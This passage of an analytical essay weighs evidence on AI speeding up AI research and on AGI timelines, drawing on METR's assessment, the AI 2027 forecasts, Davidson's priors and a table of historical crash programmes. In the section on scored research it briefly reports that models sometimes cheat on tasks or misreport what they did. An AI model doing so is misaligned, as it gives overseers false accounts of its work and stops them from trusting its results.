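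Some of that gap comes from how task length is measured. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and a specialist who knows the code may be up to ten times as fast. If the internal data use specialists' times, that could explain a factor of ten, leaving a factor of three or four. Naam attributes the rest to the messiness of real work, which benchmarks leave out.

He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasters' models predicted. Slower growth would matter more than the 33-fold gap. That gap is only about five doublings, which would take less than two years at the rate METR has measured on its benchmark. If the real horizon doubles more slowly, models will fall further behind the forecasts. But the finding covers only a few months, and employees choose which tasks to give a model. If they hand over harder work as models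 improve, the success rate can stay flat while the models get more useful.

Naam's figures are compatible with METR's. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mainly use AI as an assistant and that fully autonomous contributions are still less important. A model that reliably does 15-minute tasks can save a researcher hours if she gives it dozens a day. The internal data are therefore good evidence that models can't yet replace research staff, but weak evidence against a twofold speedup, especially since the two sets of figures come from different companies.

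### Research without a clear score

Replacing researchers would require models that can choose a good approach and recognise a worthwhile result. Kirgis and colleagues tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) by giving agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome.

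Two cases can't establish a failure rate. The original authors may also have judged work harshly when it took a different direction from their own, though few people were better placed to judge it. Other AI-written research has met a lower standard. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where reviewers usually demand less than at the main conference.

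Agents do much better when a problem comes with a score. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, a group of Claude agents, found better solutions than human researchers had to a safety problem called weak-to-strong supervision. The task is to train a strong model using only a weaker model's imperfect answers, as a stand-in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. For example, if the weak model gets 60% of questions right and the strong model gets 80% after training on correct answers, a method that brings the strong model to 75% using only the weak model's answers has closed three quarters of the gap. An agent can compute that fraction after every experiment and keep the changes that raise it.

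This is encouraging for safety research, which has far fewer people than capability research. But nobody can yet score much of what safety researchers care about, such as whether a model would behave well in a situation it has never encountered. AI may therefore speed up capability research more than the safety work that is supposed to keep up with it. Models also sometimes cheat on tasks or misreport what they did, so people have to check results that look good.

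### Four frictions

Chan and colleagues, who include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, consider what would happen if AI did all the research. They calculate that a single frontier developer has enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Even at the present pace of efficiency gains, that workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

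They name four frictions that could keep this workforce from speeding up progress.

If r, the returns to research effort, stayed at Ho and Whitfill's central estimates and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. With a fixed stock of chips, however, those estimates fall well below 1, and progress would gradually slow.

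Millions of AI researchers would have to share the same chips, which would severely limit them if experiments must grow with frontier models to be useful. Data may be less of a problem in AI research than elsewhere, because an agent can change some code, run it and learn from the result, while in biology it would have to wait for cells to grow.

Tasks that resist automation limit how much AI can speed up research. If AI did half of the work instantly and people then did the rest at their old speed, research would go at most twice as fast. Automating 90% would allow a tenfold speedup. Researchers have no data on which tasks will stay difficult. Tom Davidson and colleagues found in a theoretical model that automation could still lead to explosive progress if it advanced fast enough in both software and hardware.

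**Slow processes.** However fast the rest of the research went, each new model would still have to wait for its training run.

METR looked for such obstacles at Anthropic and saw no significant ones likely to stop further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this conclusion, because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind the conclusion. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains from automation haven't yet reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably getting close. Clark and Pachocki are well placed to know how fast that is happening, though their employers benefit if investors believe it.

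### A forecast that moved to 2027

METR's assessment led the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, to bring its forecasts forward sharply. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported the change five days after METR published. The group forecasts when AI will reach the level of a "superhuman AI researcher", which roughly means that a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the best human researchers and no AI. In August, the earliest forecast in the group was Daniel Kokotajlo's, which gave a 50% chance of reaching this milestone before 2029. All the forecasters now think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

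They infer from METR's figures that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If the pace doubled and AI explains 80% of the doubling, its effect is about that large, since 2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of so large an effect by November at less than 4%. They stress that progress 1.7 times as fast requires employees to be much more than 1.7 times as productive. If labour is a third of research input, they would have to be about five times as productive.

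The group extrapolated several trends separately.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their main model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7× estimate | February 2027 |
| Trend in models' research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in research speedup per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Trend in the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |

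The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods share much of their data. Most depend on METR's estimate, Anthropic's own figures or staff reports that METR distrusts. The earliest date is also sensitive to one assumption, and moved later when the group added a requirement that its main model match a speedup of only 1.2× in May.

METR's uncertainty also allows for a much smaller speedup from AI. If Anthropic's true acceleration is 1.3×, at the bottom of the range METR considers unsurprising, and AI explains 80% of it, then AI has made progress about 1.23 times as fast. If the 1.4× for all developers is a better guide, the figure is about 1.3. Both figures fit the 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected for this year. METR's report is a good reason to give more weight to short timelines, but its evidence is mainly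 one company's scores over one year, which is not much support for shortening them by more than a year.

The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Employers may not use AI for a job as soon as it can do it. Cunningham and colleagues make the same distinction for AI research, where slow adoption or regulation could keep people employed after a model could do their work equally well at the same cost. Even so, frontier developers would probably switch to AI sooner than other employers.

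## How to turn the cases into a forecast

The AI Futures Project's November forecast extrapolates trends in AI. A forecaster can also start from a base rate, based on how comparable efforts turned out. This guards against wishful thinking, but the base rate depends heavily on which efforts the forecaster counts as comparable.

### Reference-class forecasting

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked with a team writing a new course for Israeli high schools. Its members expected to need 18 to 30 months. One of them then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. He recalled that about 40% had given up and the others had taken seven to ten years. He also rated this team slightly below average. The team finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the course.

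The team's estimates came from what Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the inside view, in which people reason from the details of their plan. The expert's answer came from the outside view, which starts from the results of similar projects. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes reference-class forecasting, a systematic way to apply the outside view. The forecaster picks a class of past projects, works out the spread of their results, and places the new project within that spread.

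Bent Flyvbjerg's data on large transport projects show how far off the inside view can be. On average, costs exceeded forecasts by 44.7% for rail, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads. A planner with a $1 billion budget for a railway should therefore expect to pay about $1.45 billion, unless good evidence suggests this railway is different. Forecasts of use were worse, with rail lines carrying 51.4% fewer passengers than planners expected. Forecasts of an AI product's adoption based on its release date could also be too high.

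Cost forecasts didn't improve over the 70 years covered by the data. Flyvbjerg argues that poor data and models can't explain this, because their errors would average out near zero and shrink over time. He blames optimism and people who deliberately understate costs to get their projects approved. AI executives who announce dates to investors have similar incentives.

The method's main weakness is the choice of reference class. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors write in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) that this choice involves "both art and science". For a road, a planner can look up many earlier roads with recorded budgets. Two limitations that Flyvbjerg concedes are serious problems for AI. The choice is harder for unfamiliar technologies, and the outside view may miss extreme outcomes without precedent.

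### A forecast from a record of failure

When nobody has yet built something, a forecaster can still use the number of years people have spent trying. Davidson (2021) did this for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

He began with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If every attempt so far has failed, and the forecaster knows nothing else, the chance that the next one succeeds is 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of failures. The field of AI began in 1956, so by the end of 2020 it had gone 64 years without AGI. If each year counts as one attempt, the rule gives a chance of 1/66 for the next year and about 20% for the 16 years to 2036.

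Davidson rejected this answer because the rule also implies that researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten. He replaced the 50% with a more sensible starting chance, p. In the simplest version of his method,

chance that the next trial succeeds = 1/(n + 1/p)

With p = 1/300 and n = 64, the chance of success in the next year is 1/364, or about 0.27%. The chance of failure that year is 363/364, the chance of then failing the next year is 364/365, and so on. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, so the product over 16 years is 363/379, or 95.8%. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 4%.

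The 64 failures lower the annual chance only from 0.33% to 0.27%. The result depends mostly on p, which Davidson estimated from four reference classes. One contained 11 ambitious goals that scientists and engineers had reached, after a median of 75 years. Another contained well-known mathematical conjectures, each with about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in any given year. He considered all four arguments fairly weak and favoured a range for p from 1/1000 to 1/100. That range gives a 1.5% to 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036.

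A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a guide to the method, objects that research has no clear first trial, so p has no sensible value. This is a good objection to treating years of research as coin tosses. But a p of 1/300 also means that a new field with this goal starts with a 25% chance of reaching it within a century, and people can debate that figure without treating research as a series of trials.

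A more serious problem is that the method leaves out how close researchers have come to AGI. If 2026 ends without AGI, the formula adds six more failures and gives a 2.6% chance of AGI in the ten years to 2036. It would be odd to lower the forecast after seeing what models learned to do in those six years. Davidson lists this omission among the method's weaknesses and intended the result as a starting point to be adjusted using other evidence.

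### Counting research instead of years

A calendar year is a poor unit for counting trials if research budgets are growing quickly, so Davidson also counted each 1% increase in the total research done so far as one trial. This follows from the Jones model if each 1% improvement in AI is equally likely to produce AGI.

He assumed that total research in an ordinary field grows by 4.3% a year, the long-run average for American research. The number of AI papers had grown by about 11% a year. At those rates, one year of AI research contains as many trials as 2.5 ordinary years. The 64 years to 2020 therefore count as about 159 failed trials, and the next 16 years as about 40 more trials. With p still at 1/300, the chance of success by 2036 is 40/(300 + 159 + 40 − 1), or 8%, twice the earlier figure.

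If the total research done so far doubled every year for a decade after 2020, each year would count as about 16 ordinary ones, and the chance of AGI within that decade would be 26%, compared with 5% at the old growth rate. But each year of failure would also count for more, so a forecaster who expects a lot from a spending boom should lower the forecast sharply if the decade passes without AGI.

Davidson also tried counting trials by the compute used in the largest training run. His cautious case assumed that the most expensive run by 2036 would use $100 million of compute, which gave a 7% chance of AGI by that year under his central settings. His aggressive case assumed $100 billion, which raised the chance to 13%. Grok 4 had already cost about five times the cautious figure in 2025. Davidson weighted all these versions and some others by his own judgement and settled on an 8% chance, with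 a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

### How often progress jumps

Both methods assume that the future will resemble the past, so it helps to know how often technology has departed sharply from its trend. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) describes the research group AI Impacts' search for such departures.

The researchers collected inventions that people had suggested as sudden leaps, then looked for measures that those inventions might have changed, such as the speed of sending a message across the Atlantic. They ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas. They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year, and a new machine takes it to 800 five years later, the measure has made 100 years of progress in five, which is a jump of 95 years.

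Ten events clearly broke with the earlier trend by more than a century of progress:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, in height
- the steamship Great Eastern, in size
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables, in the speed of short messages
- the Paris Gun of the First World War, in altitude
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight, in speed of crossing
- the George Washington Bridge, in span
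- nuclear weapons, in energy per weight of explosive
- the first intercontinental missile, in speed of delivery
- the superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, in working temperature

Nuclear weapons produced a jump equivalent to about 7,000 years of progress. Another 53 events produced smaller or less certain jumps. AI Impacts judged that five of these clearly broke the trend by 10 to 100 years, while the other 48 occurred in trends too erratic to be sure they broke them.

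About a third of the trends contained at least one large, clear jump. This is only a loose upper bound on their frequency, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to have such jumps. The average rate was one large, clear jump per trend per thousand years, but this is harder to apply to modern technology. Nine of the ten jumps happened between 1858 and 1987, so the average is lowered by thousands of earlier years with few or no jumps.

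Neither of the AI trends in the study, chess ratings and errors in the ImageNet contest, contained a jump equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate. The 2012 Toronto network changed the whole field, but the error rate had already been falling so fast that the network's result counted as only a few years' progress. Most current AI benchmarks are too new to have the long trend this test needs.

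A jump in a measure can also come from steady progress that crosses a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years before 1919, but they couldn't hold the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Anyone who had followed both speed and range could have predicted the jump. Similarly, a model might suddenly become useful for a job once it can do every step the job requires.

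Large jumps don't always change practice, either. The first transatlantic telegraph cable worked for about a month, and its successor came eight years later. The steamship Great Eastern ran at a loss for years.

### The historical cases in one table

The table classifies the concentrated efforts described earlier in this history of crash programmes and AI drives. An effort counts as delivered if it reached its main goal within about twice the planned time. An effort with no deadline counts as delivered if it reached that goal before it ended. Spending figures are in the prices of different years, so they show only the rough scale of each effort.

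| Effort | Principles known | Clear test | Spending | Planned time | Actual time | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Yes | Yes | $22 billion | 2 years | 3 years | Yes |
| Wartime research (OSRD) | Varied | No | $9 billion | None | 5 years | Yes |
| Nuclear aircraft | Yes | Yes | $1 billion | None | Cancelled after 15 years | No |
| Apollo | Yes | Yes | $98 billion | 8.5 years | 8 years | Yes |
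| Cancer | No | No | Budget tripled | 5 years | Not reached | No |
| Energy research | Varied | No | $118 billion | 6 years | Decades | No |
| Fusion | Partly | Yes | Less than planned | 14–29 years | Not reached | No |
| Synthetic fuels | Yes | Yes | Billions authorised | 7 years | Closed after 6 years | No |
| HIV vaccine | No | Yes | Four decades of funding | 2 years to testing | Not reached | No |
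| NIH doubling | Varied | No | From $14 billion to $27 billion a year | None | No clear end | No |
| Warp Speed | Partly | Yes | Under 0.1% of GDP | 8 months | 7 months to first doses | Yes |
| Machine translation | No | Partly | $20 million | 3–5 years | 52 years | No |
| Fifth Generation | No | Partly | $417 million | 10 years | Not reached | No |
| Strategic Computing | No | No | $1 billion | 10 years | Not reached | No |
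| Driverless cars | Partly | Yes | $100 billion | 5 years | 8 years | Yes |
| Watson Health | No | No | $4 billion | None | Sold after 7 years | No |
| AlphaFold | Partly | Yes | Not published | None | 4 years | Yes |

Six of the 17 cases delivered. Forecasters can get very different estimates from the same table, depending on which cases they think resemble today's AI efforts.

| Reference class | Delivered | Share |
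|---|---|---|
| All cases | 6 of 17 | 35% |
| Clear test | 5 of 9 | 56% |
| Clear test, and principles at least partly known | 5 of 8 | 63% |
| Principles fully known | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| AI efforts | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| AI efforts with a clear test | 2 of 2 | 100% |

The last row is the least informative, though it looks the most relevant. Both of its efforts succeeded, but that would happen a quarter of the time even if such efforts failed half the time. The clearest pattern in the table is that five of the nine efforts with a fully clear test delivered, compared with only one of the eight without. With so few cases, though, recoding one or two would weaken the pattern considerably.

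Some of those codes are debatable. Fusion never received the money its planners asked for, so it may not belong in the class. Driverless cars count as delivered because Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, three years later than Google had forecast. They would still count as undelivered if the goal were a car that ordinary people in most cities can use. The choice of endpoint also determines whether machine translation took 52 years or longer.

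Planned dates are an even stricter test. Of the twelve efforts that had one, only Apollo and Warp Speed met it, and Warp Speed did so only because officials had relaxed the target.

Hindsight can affect the coding too. Coders who know how a project ended can easily conclude that the principles behind a success were already known, or that a failed project lacked some essential knowledge. A fairer method would be to have people who don't know the outcome code each project from documents written at its start.

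The list also leaves out forgotten failures. If historians have forgotten two more failures for each of the four with a clear test, the success rate for that class would fall from 5 in 9 to 5 in 17, or 29%. Nobody knows how many failures are missing, but any rate from the table is probably too high.

A forecaster could still use the table cautiously. Suppose a developer promises a system that will pass an agreed test within two years, using methods that already partly work. The remembered cases suggest about a 60% chance of success, and allowing for forgotten failures might lower that to 30%. The four successes with a target date took between 0.9 and 1.6 times as long as planned, so if the system passes, it will probably do so in about two to three years. Its use in hospitals or banks needs a separate forecast, because most of the dates in the table mark a result rather than a change in practice.

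### How forecasters have done so far

The best way to judge a forecasting method is to check its old forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this for AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). It recruited 169 people for a tournament in 2022, and 38 of the tournament's near-term questions had answers by mid-2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

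According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuaLITY (questions about long texts). So neither knowledge of the field nor skill at forecasting other things was enough to prevent the error.

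Forecasters' underestimates of progress on the MATH benchmark are a reason to expect AGI somewhat sooner than similar groups predict in reports such as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). But benchmark scores can rise quickly while models remain unreliable at ordinary work, so the size of the error on MATH doesn't show how many years to subtract from an AGI forecast.

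*AI 2027* made the opposite error. The scenario, published in April 2025, described how AI might develop month by month. Its forecasters graded the first year themselves by comparing actual progress with predicted progress on each quantity. For example, if they had expected a score to rise by 20 points and it rose by 13, the pace was 65%. The overall pace was also roughly 65%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

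The figure depends on how the forecasters combined the predictions. Counting all 15 equally gives a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. The forecasters preferred their lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which they considered less central than what the models could do. That choice is reasonable, and it made their forecast look less accurate.

Some of the shortfall came from the forecasters' starting estimate, which assumed that AI was already speeding up programmers in early 2025. METR's trial later found the opposite, so AI Futures Project thinks the grade may be too harsh. Although AI's capabilities were behind schedule, revenue grew faster than the scenario predicted, as one of the graders noted in a comment at Second Thoughts.

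The forecasters judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on pace. They had expected AI agents that act as personal assistants to appear in 2025 but struggle to gain wide use, which is what happened. They had also expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the lead was two months at most. Descriptive predictions are easier to grade generously than numerical ones, and the forecasters graded these themselves.

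At 65% of the predicted pace, the period in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, the group shifted that period to mid-2028 through mid-2030. In early 2026, the median forecast of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, put full coding automation alone in the early 2030s. By November, he and his colleagues thought that a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027. New evidence justified some change, but the forecast moved by several years in less than a year, which suggests that any single date from this method should have wide error bars.

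Forecasters have been better at predicting spending than at predicting what it would buy. Scott Alexander's review of two compute-based forecasts, by Davidson and his colleague Ajeya Cotra, found that both were fairly close on how much developers would spend and how cheap computing would become (quoted by a reader under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). But the forecasts assumed that algorithmic efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, while the actual rate was about 200%. Over five years, those rates compound to gains of 3.7-fold and 243-fold. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of one image-recognition task, on which researchers had already made the easy improvements.

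Her mistake was partly choosing a poor reference class. It also shows why a forecaster should test each input separately, because one badly chosen growth rate can make a detailed model wrong by years even when its budgets, chip figures and arithmetic are right.
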